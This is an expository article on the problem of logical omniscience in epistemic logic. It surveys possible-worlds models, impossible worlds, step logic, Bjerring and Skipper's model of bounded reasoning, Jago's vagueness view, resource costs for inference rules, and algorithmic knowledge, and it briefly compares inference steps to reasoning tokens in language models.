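# Logical omniscience and what an agent can work out in limited time

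## What logical omniscience is and why it is a problem

Logical omniscience is the property of believing every logical consequence of what one believes, including every logical truth. No person or machine has it. Chess players can know the rules without knowing which positions are lost, and students who accept the axioms of arithmetic can fail to recognize theorems that follow from them. Yet in the standard model of belief used in philosophy, economics and computer science, every agent is logically omniscient. This follows from the model's central definition, so a modeller cannot fix it by adjusting a detail. Since the 1960s, logicians have been looking for a definition under which agents believe only the consequences they can work out.

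### Belief as truth at every open world

The model descends from the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be that obey the laws of logic. An agent's information rules out some of these worlds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Zoe hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. She hears no barking, but there may still be a dog. If we consider only whether the yard contains a hen and whether it contains a dog, there are four worlds: hen and dog, hen alone, dog alone, and neither. The clucking rules out the last two. Zoe knows there is a hen because both remaining worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one of them does.

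The general definition of belief has the same form. An agent believes p if and only if p is true at every world compatible with what the agent believes. We start with the set of compatible worlds and use it to define the individual beliefs. The definition of knowledge replaces "believes" with "knows". Much of the literature is about knowledge, which differs from belief in that one can know only truths, but this difference seldom matters to the problem of logical omniscience.

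Logical omniscience follows in three lines:

1. Suppose the agent believes p. Then p is true at every world compatible with what it believes.
2. Suppose p entails q. Then q is true at every possible world at which p is true.
3. So q is true at every world compatible with what the agent believes, which means that the agent believes q.

An agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, whether from one alone or several together, because all its beliefs are true at every world compatible with them. Logical truths are true at every world, so every agent believes them.

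Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, illustrate the result with the Peano axioms, the standard assumptions about the natural numbers, and Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture follows from the axioms, then on the model everyone who believes the axioms believes the conjecture. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, points out that if the conjecture is false, arithmetic can prove it false, because checking a counterexample against the smaller primes takes finitely many steps. In that case, everyone who believes the axioms disbelieves the conjecture. The model therefore allows a number theorist who accepts the axioms to be undecided about the conjecture only if it is true but does not follow from them, even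 though such indecision is very ordinary.

The same result can be derived from axioms for knowledge instead of worlds. Write Kφ for "the agent knows φ". In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella list two principles that hold in the standard model: if Kφ and K(φ → ψ), then Kψ; and if φ is valid, meaning true at every world in every model, then Kφ. Suppose φ → ψ is valid. The second principle implies that the agent knows φ → ψ, and the first then implies that if the agent knows φ, the agent also knows ψ.

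A set of beliefs is closed under a relation if it contains everything that the relation yields from its members. Logical omniscience is closure under entailment, and Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, sets out six weaker conditions that follow from it. These vary considerably in strength. One requires anyone who knows "φ and ψ" to know φ and to know ψ, which is hard to dispute. Another requires anyone who knows φ to know "φ or ψ" for any ψ. By this condition alone, a medieval farmer who knows that it is raining also knows "it is raining or protons contain quarks".

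### Hintikka's two replies

Hintikka recognized the problem in 1962. He wrote that one cannot infer that someone knows q merely because q follows from something he knows, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". His first reply kept the model but reinterpreted it. Suppose a man knows p, and q follows from p. If he says that he does not know whether q, Hintikka calls his position indefensible, meaning that an argument he would be willing to accept could lead him to conclude q. On this reading, the model describes which combinations of claims a person can defend.

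Jago finds that the reply fails on either reading of "argument". If it means an argument that this particular person would accept, the reply gives the wrong results. Some sentences are too long for anybody to parse, and a logician who rejects some classical rules will not accept a proof that uses them, yet in the model the agent still knows the conclusion in both cases. If "argument" means any proof at all, the reply amounts only to the claim that the model ascribes knowledge of q whenever q can be proved from what the agent knows, which is the feature that needed a defence.

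Logical omniscience also causes problems when people apply the model. Halpern and Pucella mention computer security, where an analyst wants to reason about an eavesdropper who cannot factor a large number. A logically omniscient eavesdropper who knows the number also knows its factors. Parikh raises the case of people whose beliefs conflict. No possible world is compatible with contradictory beliefs, so every sentence is vacuously true at all the compatible worlds, and a person with one unnoticed contradiction would believe everything.

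By 1975 Hintikka had changed his mind about the model. He now presented the problem as four claims that cannot all be true: that a person knows what is true at all the worlds open to her, that people fail to know some consequences of what they know, that logical truths are the sentences true at every possible world, and that every world open to a person is logically possible. He gave up the fourth, because people who cannot work out all the consequences of their knowledge have to consider scenarios that look possible but contain a hidden contradiction. Such a scenario is an impossible world, where the laws of logic may fail. For example, the Peano axioms might hold there while some theorem of arithmetic does not.

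Hintikka wanted the contradictions to be subtle. He pictured the objects in a world as balls in an urn that someone draws one at a time to test a sentence. In an ordinary world the set of balls stays the same throughout, but in an impossible one it changes after so many draws that testing a sentence of limited complexity (one with few "for every" and "there is" clauses nested inside one another) does not reveal the change. This addresses only part of the problem, because it weakens the logic of "every" and "some" but not that of "and", "or" and "not". An agent still believes every truth that depends on those last three words alone, however long it is.

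### Too little logic

One could instead place no restrictions on impossible worlds. Halpern and Pucella define an impossible world by a list of the sentences true at it, and any list is allowed. They then recall a theorem that, for any finite set of sentences, there is a model of this kind in which the agent knows exactly the sentences in that set. If the set contains only "p and q", the agent knows "p and q" but knows neither p nor q. If the set is empty, the agent knows nothing, not even that p is p. These models avoid logical omniscience, but they also don't require any connection between one thing the agent knows and another.

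A mild restriction does not help much. If at least one of the worlds open to the agent must be a genuine possible world, the agent can no longer have beliefs that contradict each other, but it can still believe "p and q" without believing p.

Real agents are somewhere in between, and Bjerring and Skipper use a test to describe where. Suppose you believe that it is raining, and that if it is raining the streets are wet. If someone asks you whether the streets are wet, you can say "yes" at once. An agent is logically competent if it does not miss the easy consequences of its beliefs, though it may miss hard ones. Without assuming this competence, we could not explain even the most ordinary behaviour. In another of their examples, a person in poor health sees heavy snow, believes she should wear a winter jacket in heavy snow, and puts the jacket on. Her two beliefs and her wish to stay well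 explain the action only if she can put the beliefs together.

What counts as easy varies from one agent to another. An experienced logician sees immediately that "if not q, then not p" entails "it is not the case that p and not q", but a first-year student may need to work it out on paper. Even clever people sometimes get easy problems wrong. Parikh cites a puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents is tempting, and 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong. Competence should therefore be defined by what an agent is able to work out, even if it sometimes does not bother to do so.

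Later proposals mostly aim for this middle ground, where agents are competent but not omniscient. The obvious rule, that agents believe every easy consequence of their beliefs, makes them omniscient again, because long proofs are chains of easy steps.

### Ideal agents, implicit belief and availability

Some modellers think logical omniscience is not a problem, because all models idealise and this one idealises reasoning. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had defended the possible-worlds account of belief, examined this argument in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991). He distinguished two ways to understand the idealisation and found both unsatisfactory. On the first, the model describes the ordinary beliefs of an ideal agent with unlimited powers of reasoning. On the second, it describes the implicit beliefs of ordinary agents, where a person implicitly believes whatever follows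 from what she believes in the ordinary sense.

An ideal agent of this sort never deliberates, calculates or looks for a proof, because it already has every result. A theory of such agents therefore leaves out reasoning, which is a large part of what a theory of belief is supposed to help us understand. This is unlike a physicist ignoring friction when it makes only a small difference to the motion under study. Some philosophers also question whether the ideal agent is the right standard for the rest of us. Dogramaci, in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, argues that no reading of "ideally rational" makes it defensible to claim that an ideally rational person would have to be logically omniscient. Bjerring and Skipper take a related view from the philosopher Paul Weirich, that agents with limited powers can be fully rational by meeting every standard that applies to agents with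 those limits.

Implicit belief applies to real people, but it explains little of what they do. A student who believes the axioms implicitly believes the theorem in the exam question, yet she may still leave the page blank. We still need an account of the beliefs she acts on. Jago reports the same complaint from the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, that the idealised logic leaves us without a logic of explicit knowledge. Stalnaker doubted that explicit beliefs are just the ones stored as sentences in memory. Hardly anyone has stored the sentence "30,412 is greater than 7", yet anyone who can read it will agree immediately. People can also take an hour to recall a name they have stored.

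Stalnaker's own suggestion is that to believe something is to have that information available to guide what one does, whether or not one has ever used it. Take a warehouse clerk who knows that a crate holds 8,633 bolts. She can fill in the invoice and reorder the right number. But if someone asks her to lay the bolts out in a full rectangle with several equal rows, she has no idea whether it can be done or how, even though the answer, 89 rows of 97, follows from the number she knows. She has the count available but not its factors. What is available may also depend on the use. A shrewd chess player can have information available for choosing a move but not for answering a question.

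*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses at length a toy machine of Stalnaker's that shows how small a change can make information available. The machine receives two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. The states of A and B together settle whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing the machine does depends on that. If we add a component C that gives one signal when A and B agree and another when they differ, the machine can respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Component C gives the machine no new information about the two numbers, but it lets the machine use the information it already had.

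Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives the example of a bad chess move. He moves a piece and overlooks that his opponent can now mate him in two. A friend explains that the bishop can go to a certain square, that Schwarz must then make one of two replies, and that each allows mate. Schwarz already knew every statement in the explanation. He says his problem is "one of access, not ignorance", and he also uses the case against impossible worlds. If he had in mind an impossible world in which the move was safe, no description of that world seems right, including one in which the bishop could not move. This suggests that impossible-worlds models record what an agent fails to believe without explaining the failure. It does not refute the models, which can still be used to keep track of such failures.

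### Steps and time

Information can be more or less available to an agent. Some consequences of our beliefs occur to us as soon as someone asks, others take a minute or an afternoon to work out, and some would take longer than anyone has. A theory that counts available information as belief therefore needs a measure of how hard a consequence is to reach. The main proposals either count the steps of inference between the agent's beliefs and the consequence or measure how long the agent's own procedures take to reach it.

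An inference rule lets one write down a sentence of a certain form given sentences of certain other forms. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets one write "q" given "p" and "if p then q". A derivation is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either a premise or comes from earlier sentences by a rule. The derivation length is the number of steps, or rule applications. For example, deriving "r" from the premises "p", "if p then q" and "if q then r" takes two steps, because one application of modus ponens gives "q" and a second gives "r". The length depends on which rules are available, since a system with more rules may derive "r" in one step.

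An algorithm is a mechanical procedure that fixes what to do at each stage, so one can ask how long it runs. To find out whether a number is prime, for instance, one can divide it by 2, by 3, by 4 and so on, and stop at the first division that leaves no remainder or when the candidates below the number run out. Inference rules have no running time of their own, because they permit steps without fixing which one to take. Someone with three premises and ten rules may have many possible next steps, most of them useless. Schwarz lists poor indexing among the reasons why an agent may fail to retrieve what it knows. A badly indexed memory makes a derivation take more time without making it longer. Schwarz is not sure that any simple measure will do, because access may depend on details of an agent's make-up that follow no general pattern.

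Both kinds of measure have a counterpart in language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It runs a text through its layers once, in what is called a forward pass, to compute a probability for each possible next token. To write a sentence, it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. Many current models write intermediate text before they answer, and the tokens of that text are called reasoning tokens. Each one requires another forward pass, so a model that writes more of them does more computation before it answers.

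## Measuring access by the number of inference steps

The idea of counting inference steps comes from artificial intelligence research in the 1980s. A program that acts in the world draws its conclusions one after another, and things change while it reasons. Ordinary logic leaves this out because it concerns only whether a sentence can be derived from given premises. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, compare this to collecting theorems in a "final tray" without regard to when or how each one got there. They wanted to describe what an agent believes at a particular moment, even if it will believe more later, and called their formalism step logic.

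### Step logic

Step logic divides time into ticks. At each tick, the agent applies one round of its inference rules to what it believed at the previous tick and adds every resulting conclusion. It can also receive observations from outside. If an agent believes "p" and "if p then q" at tick 4, it can believe "q" at tick 5.

*A Preliminary Excursion into Step-Logics* (Drapkin and Perlis, 1986) presents the simplest version. It describes an agent that does propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", with modus ponens as its only rule. The agent starts with no beliefs and keeps everything it proves. At tick i it can use only axioms that have at most i connectives and contain only the first i sentence letters, so it has finitely many beliefs at any tick. Drapkin and Perlis show that their theory settles, for every sentence and every tick, whether the agent has proved the sentence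 by then. Given enough ticks, the agent would prove any given truth of propositional logic, but it would never have proved them all.

A puzzle about three wise men motivates measuring access by the number of inference steps. A king has three white cards and two black ones. He throws two away and places one behind each man. The men sit in a line, so the man at the back sees the other two cards, the man in the middle sees only the front man's card, and the front man sees none. They have thirty minutes to work out the colour of their own cards. After 29 minutes of silence, the front man announces that his card is white. The man at the back would have known that his own card was white, and said so, if both cards ahead of him had been black. From his silence, the others can infer that at least one of their cards is white. The man in the middle could then have worked out that his own card was white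 if the front card had been black, but he stayed silent too. The front man can use this silence only because he has some idea of how long the others need to think. *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* later modelled the puzzle in step logic.

More advanced step logics also let an agent drop beliefs. An agent that believes "it is now 3:00" has to give up this belief as time passes. The agent also needs a step to check its own beliefs, so it can conclude only that it did not believe a certain sentence one step earlier.

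An agent that draws every possible conclusion at every tick soon has too many to manage. Suppose it starts with eight beliefs and one rule, which lets it join any two beliefs with "and". The first round yields 64 conjunctions, if we count order and let a belief pair with itself. After three rounds the agent has about 27 million beliefs. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis wanted the number of conclusions at each tick to be small as well as finite, but acknowledged that their formalism did not yet ensure this.

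Bjerring and Skipper took their picture of reasoning from this work, but they count individual rule applications instead of rounds. The two counts can differ a lot. In the example, the agent reaches a conjunction of all eight original beliefs after three rounds, because each round combines many pairs. Deriving the same conjunction takes seven applications of the rule.

### Trivial consequences and the collapse argument

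Bjerring and Skipper represent an agent's powers of reasoning by a set R of inference rules and a number n. A sentence is a trivial consequence of some beliefs if one can derive it from them in at most n applications of the rules in R. Suppose R contains only modus ponens and n is 2. On a winter morning, a caretaker has four beliefs:

- p: it froze overnight
- p → q: if it froze overnight, a pipe has burst
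- q → r: if a pipe has burst, the cellar has flooded
- r → s: if the cellar has flooded, the boiler has gone out

Deriving q takes one application of modus ponens, deriving r takes two and deriving s takes three. So q and r are trivial consequences of the caretaker's beliefs, but s is not.

It is tempting to say that a competent agent believes every trivial consequence of her beliefs. The collapse argument shows that she would then believe s as well. Suppose the caretaker's beliefs are closed under trivial consequence:

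1. She believes p, p → q and q → r. Two applications of modus ponens lead from these to r, so r is a trivial consequence of her beliefs, and she believes r.
2. Her beliefs therefore include both r and r → s. One application leads from these to s, so s is also a trivial consequence of her beliefs, and she believes s.

The same reasoning works for a derivation of any length. Each line follows from earlier lines by one application of a rule, so if the caretaker believes the earlier lines, she believes that one too, and so on to the conclusion. This holds for any n of at least 1. If R is a complete set of rules for classical logic, she is logically omniscient. If R contains only modus ponens, she believes everything that can be derived from her beliefs by modus ponens.

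The argument applies "trivial" to all her beliefs, including the derived ones. One could instead hold the four original beliefs fixed and say that she believes whatever lies within two steps of them. She would then believe r but not s, without contradiction. But she would also believe r → s, so she would be missing a belief only one step away from two she holds, and we wanted closure in order to rule out such lapses. Any reasoner who does not believe all the consequences of her beliefs will fail to believe something that follows from them in a single step.

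Impossible worlds do not help, even though we can choose freely which sentences are true at them. To make sure that an agent believes the trivial consequences of her beliefs, we could require each world open to her to be closed under trivial consequence. But to avoid omniscience, at least one of those worlds would have to leave out some more distant consequence of the sentences true at it, and no world can meet both demands. Suppose the caretaker's four beliefs are true at a world that is closed under trivial consequence. Then r is true there, and since r → s is also true there, so is s.

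Some logicians require impossible worlds to obey a logic weaker than classical logic, such as one in which a contradiction does not entail everything. Bjerring and Skipper object that the agent is then omniscient with respect to the weaker logic, which is hardly more realistic. Their example is a computer program that generates proofs in classical propositional logic. All its reasoning is classical, and it misses consequences only because its computing power is limited, so a weaker logic would give the wrong account of what it misses.

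### Believing after n steps

Bjerring and Skipper conclude that a competent agent need not already believe the trivial consequences of her beliefs. She only has to be able to infer them, and a question can prompt her to do so. If someone asks the caretaker whether the cellar has flooded, she infers r and answers "yes", though she did not believe r before the question. Skipper had worked on this idea earlier, under his former surname, in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience* (Rasmussen 2015). He argues there that many responses to logical omniscience fail because they do not properly separate knowledge from reasoning.

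The formal model has an operator ⟨n⟩ for reasoning. "Bp" means that the agent believes p, and "⟨n⟩Bp" means that the agent believes p after some n steps of reasoning, where n is an upper limit. The truth conditions are:

- Bp is true if and only if p is true at every world open to the agent.
- ⟨n⟩Bp is true if and only if every world open to the agent has an n-expansion at which p is true.

An n-expansion of an impossible world is an impossible world where all the same sentences are true, and perhaps others that can be derived from them within n steps. A possible world already contains all its consequences, so its only n-expansion is itself. To ensure that the expansions exist, Bjerring and Skipper assume that there is an impossible world for every incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences.

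Suppose only one world is open to the caretaker, and the only sentences true at it are her four beliefs. Br is false because r is not true at that world. But ⟨2⟩Br is true because the world has a 2-expansion at which q and r are also true. ⟨2⟩Bs is false because s is not true at any 2-expansion, but ⟨3⟩Bs is true.

The paper's main theorem is that if an agent can come to believe certain premises in m₁, m₂, …, mₖ steps, and a conclusion follows from those premises within n steps, then she can come to believe the conclusion within m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ + n steps. For example, if she can reach p in one step and p → q in two, she can reach q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. If she already believes the premises, every m is zero, and she can reach the conclusion within n steps. It follows that ⟨n⟩B holds for every trivial consequence of her beliefs, so she is competent.

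The collapse argument no longer works because the steps add up. Since ⟨2⟩Br is true and the caretaker believes r → s, the theorem gives us ⟨3⟩Bs, but not ⟨2⟩Bs.

However, the limit applies to each question separately. Once someone has asked the caretaker about the cellar, she believes r, and s is only one step away. A questioner could lead her through a proof of any length this way. This is somewhat realistic, since teachers do something similar with students, but in the model the caretaker never gets tired.

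The truth condition for ⟨n⟩B also has an odd consequence, because the derivation can differ from one world to the next. Suppose two worlds are open to an agent, one where only a and a → q are true and another where only b and b → q are true. No sentence is true at both worlds, so the agent believes nothing. Yet q can be derived in one step at each world, so ⟨1⟩Bq is true, and the agent can apparently infer q in one step without believing any premises. One could defend this as reasoning by cases, since q follows whichever world is the right one, but that would take a person extra work. Requiring the agent to believe the premises would rule out such inferences, but then a list of her beliefs would be enough to determine what she can infer, and the worlds would add little.

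### Jago on what an agent determinately misses

In *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, Jago (2013) responds to the same conflict differently. He writes about knowledge but thinks almost everything he says also applies to belief. An agent has what he calls an epistemic oversight when she fails to know a trivial consequence of what she knows. The collapse argument implies that everyone who is not logically omniscient has some epistemic oversights. Yet it seems we cannot attribute any particular oversight to an agent without treating her as irrational.

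One could reply that the agent has not drawn the inference yet, which is close to Bjerring and Skipper's view. Jago rejects this reply because we believe many things that we have never explicitly considered. Someone who makes plans for next week, for example, believes that the world will not end before then. Jago's test for belief, which he admits is fallible, is whether a sincere and attentive agent would assent if asked. Trivial consequences seem to pass, so by this test the caretaker already believes that the cellar has flooded. The philosopher Zeynep Soysal, who measures access by time, also objects that agents already believe such easy conclusions.

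Jago's own solution relies on a comparison with the sorites paradox. Guests at a party take sweets from a box. Taking 3 sweets is not greedy and taking 1,000 is, but it never seems that one more sweet could make the difference. There is a cut-off somewhere between the two numbers, but nobody can say where. Jago thinks that an agent's knowledge ends in the same way somewhere along a long derivation. The agent misses some trivial consequence of what she knows, but there is no particular one that she determinately misses. He also holds that one can rationally assert only what is determinate, so we can never rationally assert that she knows certain premises but not a particular obvious conclusion.

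His formal model also measures the size of proofs, but uses it to rank impossible worlds. A world's rank is the number of lines in the smallest proof that exposes a contradiction in it. If p and p → q are true at a world and q is false there, its rank is 3. The higher the rank, the better hidden the contradiction, and the more plausible the world is as a possibility. We then choose a cut-off and leave out the worlds whose contradictions are too obvious. A conclusion is trivial if it is not false at any remaining world where the premises are true.

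In the caretaker's case, it takes a 3-line proof to expose a world where her beliefs are true and q is false. The corresponding proofs for r and s have 5 and 7 lines. If we leave out all worlds of rank 5 or below, q and r are trivial and s is not, as on Bjerring and Skipper's measure with n = 2. But the two measures treat some rules differently. Modus tollens, the inference from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A", takes 5 lines on Jago's measure, as many as two applications of modus ponens.

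None of the remaining worlds where the caretaker's beliefs are true makes q false. But q may be neither true nor false at some of them, in which case she does not know q. Jago makes this failure indeterminate by adding a family of alternatives to the set of worlds open to the agent. If a sentence is not false at any open world, one of the alternatives leaves out the impossible worlds where it is not true, so she knows the sentence on that alternative. A claim about her knowledge is determinate only if it holds on every alternative, so it is never determinate that she fails to know q. By contrast, s may be false at some of the open worlds, so she can determinately fail to know s. This result follows almost immediately from how Jago defines the alternatives, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that epistemic oversights are indeterminate.

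Bjerring and Skipper raise five objections to Jago. One is that his indeterminacy is unnecessary, because an agent who determinately misses a trivial consequence can still be competent if she can infer it when she needs it. Another is that the comparison with the sorites paradox assumes what it is meant to support. The two cases are alike only if nobody can say where the agent's knowledge ends, which is the claim in dispute.

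Bjerring and Skipper's counterexample is a simple artificial agent. It believes only p₁ and a finite chain of conditionals, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on. It can apply modus ponens only once, so the only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂. It does not believe p₂, and there seems to be nothing indeterminate about this. Yet it can immediately answer "yes" if someone asks whether p₂ is true. Bjerring and Skipper can explain this answer by the one inference the agent can make. They object that Jago cannot, since calling the lack of belief indeterminate does not show where the answer comes from.

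Bjerring and Skipper's last objection concerns an agent whose beliefs have many trivial consequences. We ask her about each consequence, and she always says "yes". Each answer gives us good reason to ascribe the belief to her, but we also know that there is at least one she doesn't believe. They think Jago has to say that we lose some of our justification while we are asking the questions, and that he doesn't explain how this happens.

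Jago's test of assent suggests a reply to the counterexample. The artificial agent says "yes" when asked about p₂, so by this test it already believes p₂ and has not missed it. But the same difficulty then arises for p₃, which is now a trivial consequence of the agent's beliefs. The agent cannot say "yes" to p₃, because it would need to apply modus ponens twice, so it seems to miss p₃ determinately. Jago could answer that an agent with such a strict limit is not rational in the relevant sense, since he intends triviality as a norm for rational agents, not a description of their psychology. Even so, his view is much more plausible for people, who have no sharp limit that we know of, than for a machine built with one.

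The objection about justification seems weaker. An author can have good reason to believe each sentence in a long book and also good reason to believe that the book contains a mistake. Besides, if questions prompt inferences, as Bjerring and Skipper hold, an agent's answer is evidence of what she believes after hearing the question but does not show that she already believed it.

### Charging a cost for each rule

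In Bjerring and Skipper's model, applying any rule counts as one step. Solaki, Berto and Smets (2019), in *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking*, cite experiments suggesting that people find modus tollens harder than modus ponens. They name Bjerring and Skipper's work as the closest forerunner of their own model, but give each rule its own operator and its own resource requirements, which can cover several resources, such as time and memory. The agent starts with a limited capacity in each, and every inference uses some of it up.

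In one of their examples, an agent has 5 units of time and 10 of memory, and she knows "not not A" and "if A then B". Inferring "A" from "not not A" takes 3 units of time and 1 of memory, which leaves her with 2 and 9. Inferring "B" by modus ponens takes 2 of each, which leaves her with no time and 7 units of memory. Joining "A" and "B" into "A and B" would take another 2 of each, so she does not have the time to infer it, even though she knows both parts.

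If the caretaker has the same capacity, she can infer q and r but not s. Each use of modus ponens takes 2 units of time, so after two uses she has only 1 unit left. This matches the earlier result for n = 2, but now a second question does not restore the capacity she has used, so the questioner cannot lead her from r to s unless her capacity increases. Solaki and colleagues suggest that external aids, such as notes, could increase it.

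Reasoning can also rule out worlds in this model. No impossible world open to an agent contains both a sentence and its negation. If the agent applies a rule at such a world and the conclusion contradicts something true there, she recognizes that the world is impossible and discards it. In Bjerring and Skipper's model, reasoning only adds sentences to worlds, so uncovering a contradiction does not rule any out.

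The title refers to a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In the model, an agent takes in new information without effort by changing which worlds she finds most plausible, and only deliberate inferences require effort. Solaki and colleagues use this to represent the framing effect, in which people respond differently to two equivalent descriptions. In their example, Jill knows that the odds of surviving the month after an operation are 90%, and that if so, mortality within the month is 10%. She has already concluded that the operation is safe, but she has not worked out the mortality figure. One application of modus ponens would give her that figure, while another, requiring the same effort, would only confirm that the operation is safe.

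*The effort of reasoning*, by Smets and Solaki, develops a related system for the individual deductive steps of agents with limited powers. Solaki and colleagues regard their own model as a standard for rational agents as well as a description of them. By this standard, other things being equal, an agent ought to reason as far as her resources allow and no further. To apply it to a real person, we would need to know how much of her resources each rule uses. The numbers in the examples are only illustrations, and they leave the real ones to experiments.

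### What R and n leave unsettled

Bjerring and Skipper leave R and n open so that others can choose values to suit the agents they study. The choice of R greatly affects which consequences count as trivial. If R contains only modus tollens, then "not p" is the only trivial consequence of "if p then q" and "not q", however large n is. With some rules, even an obvious sentence like "30,412 is greater than 7" has a very long derivation. Suppose we start from the facts that 8 is greater than 7, 9 is greater than 8 and so on, and our only rule is that if a is greater than b and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c. Reaching the conclusion then takes 30,404 steps, whereas it takes one step with a rule for comparing the number of digits.

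Adding rules to R can also have the same effect as increasing n. Suppose we add a rule that leads directly from A, A → B and B → C to C. With n = 1, the caretaker can now reach q and r but not s, exactly as she could with modus ponens alone and n = 2. We cannot tell from her answers about the pipe, the cellar and the boiler which description is right, but other questions might help. For example, deriving c from a, b and a → (b → c) takes two applications of modus ponens, and the new rule does not shorten this. We could in principle find out which rules an agent uses, but we would have to ask many questions, and some of them might change what she believes.

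The step count also depends on which beliefs the agent starts with. If the caretaker has long believed that a frost floods the cellar, she can reach r in one step instead of two. So to apply the measure, we need to separate the beliefs she starts with from those she would have to infer. The test of assent does not separate them, since she would say "yes" to both.

The treatment of contradictions also depends on R. Bjerring and Skipper allow an agent to believe both a sentence and its negation. If R includes the classical rule that anything follows from a contradiction, every sentence is one step away for such an agent. With a weaker set of rules, fewer sentences follow from the contradiction. Bjerring and Skipper do not choose between these options.

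There may also be no exact value of n for a real person. The number of steps she can manage may vary with the subject matter and with how tired or interested she is. One could treat n as vague and so keep both part of Jago's view and the idea that competence is an ability. But even with an exact n, we would know only that a short derivation exists, not whether the agent would find it. Soysal also objects that length is a poor measure of how easy an inference is.

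## Measuring access by the time an agent's algorithm takes

One can measure access by asking the agent a question and timing the answer, instead of counting the steps in a derivation. The time includes any search for a derivation, and the method also works for answers that involve no derivation, such as those the agent recalls from memory. The measure uses the procedure the agent would actually run, even if someone with a better procedure could answer sooner.

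### Knowledge as behaviour

Rohit Parikh took an early step in this direction in 1987. In *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, Soysal (2023) quotes his conclusion that "real knowledge is not a set but a behaviour". On this view, we learn what someone knows from what she does, including how she answers questions, and people can do things that no logically omniscient agent would do.

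Parikh (2007), in *Logical Omniscience in the Many Agent Case*, illustrates the idea with a game. Ann sees the number 1243 on a blackboard and has three buttons, for "prime", "composite" and "don't know". A correct answer wins her $1, a wrong one costs her $10, and "don't know" costs nothing. Since 1243 is 11 × 113, the standard model implies that anyone who can see the number knows it is composite. But Ann may be unable to tell whether numbers above 100 are prime, in which case she should press "don't know" unless her chance of guessing correctly is at least 10/11, or about 91%.

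Bob can see Ann and the blackboard but not her buttons, and he bets on which one she presses. If he bets on "composite" and she presses "don't know", he loses $10, even though the number is composite. So whether Bob is right about what Ann knows depends on what she does, which the blackboard doesn't show. Parikh defines a state of knowledge for a group as a set of strategies on which no player expects to lose money. He also proves that a general version of the game has only one Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In that equilibrium, everyone answers as a logically omniscient agent would. This is still the best way to play, but players can have knowledge without being logically omniscient.

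In his paper on sentences and propositions, Parikh treats belief similarly. A person endorses a sentence if she chooses "Yes" over "No" and "Not sure" when someone asks whether she thinks it is true. If she endorses some premises but not a conclusion that follows from them, her belief state is incomplete. If she answers "No" to the conclusion, her belief state is also incoherent. He holds that animals and small children also have beliefs, which show in choices that don't involve language.

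The blackboard game has no time limit. Ann could try dividing 1243 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 before she presses a button, and she would win the same dollar as someone who recognized the answer at sight.

### Algorithms that return "yes", "no" or "?"

In *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), Halpern, Moses and Vardi include the agent's procedure for answering questions in the model. They divide the agent's state into its local data, which is the information it has so far, and its local algorithm, which is the procedure. The algorithm takes a sentence and the data and returns "yes", "no" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the sentence if and only if the algorithm returns "yes".

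Blackjack players can differ in both their data and their algorithms. A novice's data may cover only the cards in her hand and on the table, while an expert also remembers cards from earlier rounds. Even with the same data, the expert can work out more. In cryptography, two people may receive the same encrypted message when only one has the key. The message contains all the information about the original text, so in the standard model both know what it says, but only the person with the key can decrypt it efficiently.

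Every yes-or-no question has a trivial algorithm that answers it correctly. For Goldbach's conjecture, it is either the program that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no". But being able to run both programs is not enough to know whether the conjecture is true. Halpern and colleagues conclude that having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it, so they make the algorithm an agent would actually use part of the agent's state.

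This also helps with a doubt raised by Parikh, who argues that computational complexity cannot explain why we do not know the answer to an individual question. Complexity theory classifies infinite families of questions, and any single truth has a very short proof in some system that takes it as an axiom. Parikh seems right about complexity theory, but we can still ask how long a particular person's procedure would take on a particular question.

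In this model, "no" means that the agent does not know the sentence to be true, and "?" means that it cannot compute whether it knows. If a coin is hidden under a cup, a good algorithm returns "no" both to "the coin shows heads" and to "the coin shows tails". Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm sound if it returns "yes" only to sentences that are true in every situation compatible with the agent's information, and "no" only to sentences that are false in at least one of those situations. If an algorithm is not sound, its "yes" expresses a belief, which may be mistaken.

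Soundness is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound. Halpern and colleagues therefore also define completeness, which requires the algorithm to always answer "yes" or "no". They suggest that an agent is more expert the less often it returns "?".

On its own, the definition requires as little logic of an agent as unrestricted impossible worlds do, since for any finite set of sentences there is an algorithm that returns "yes" to exactly those sentences. Halpern and Pucella note that the two approaches differ only for infinite sets, where algorithmic knowledge requires a program that can determine which sentences belong to the set.

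The definition also leaves out time. Halpern and colleagues divide the history of a system into rounds, and a local algorithm always finishes within one round. The modeller decides how long a round is and can spread a longer calculation over several rounds. Step logic is then a special case in which the data is a list of the sentences derived so far and the algorithm checks whether a given sentence is on it. Soysal objects that without a time limit, the definition gives the wrong results about action. A baseball outfielder who would need three hours to calculate where a ball will land does not know where it will land while it is in the air.

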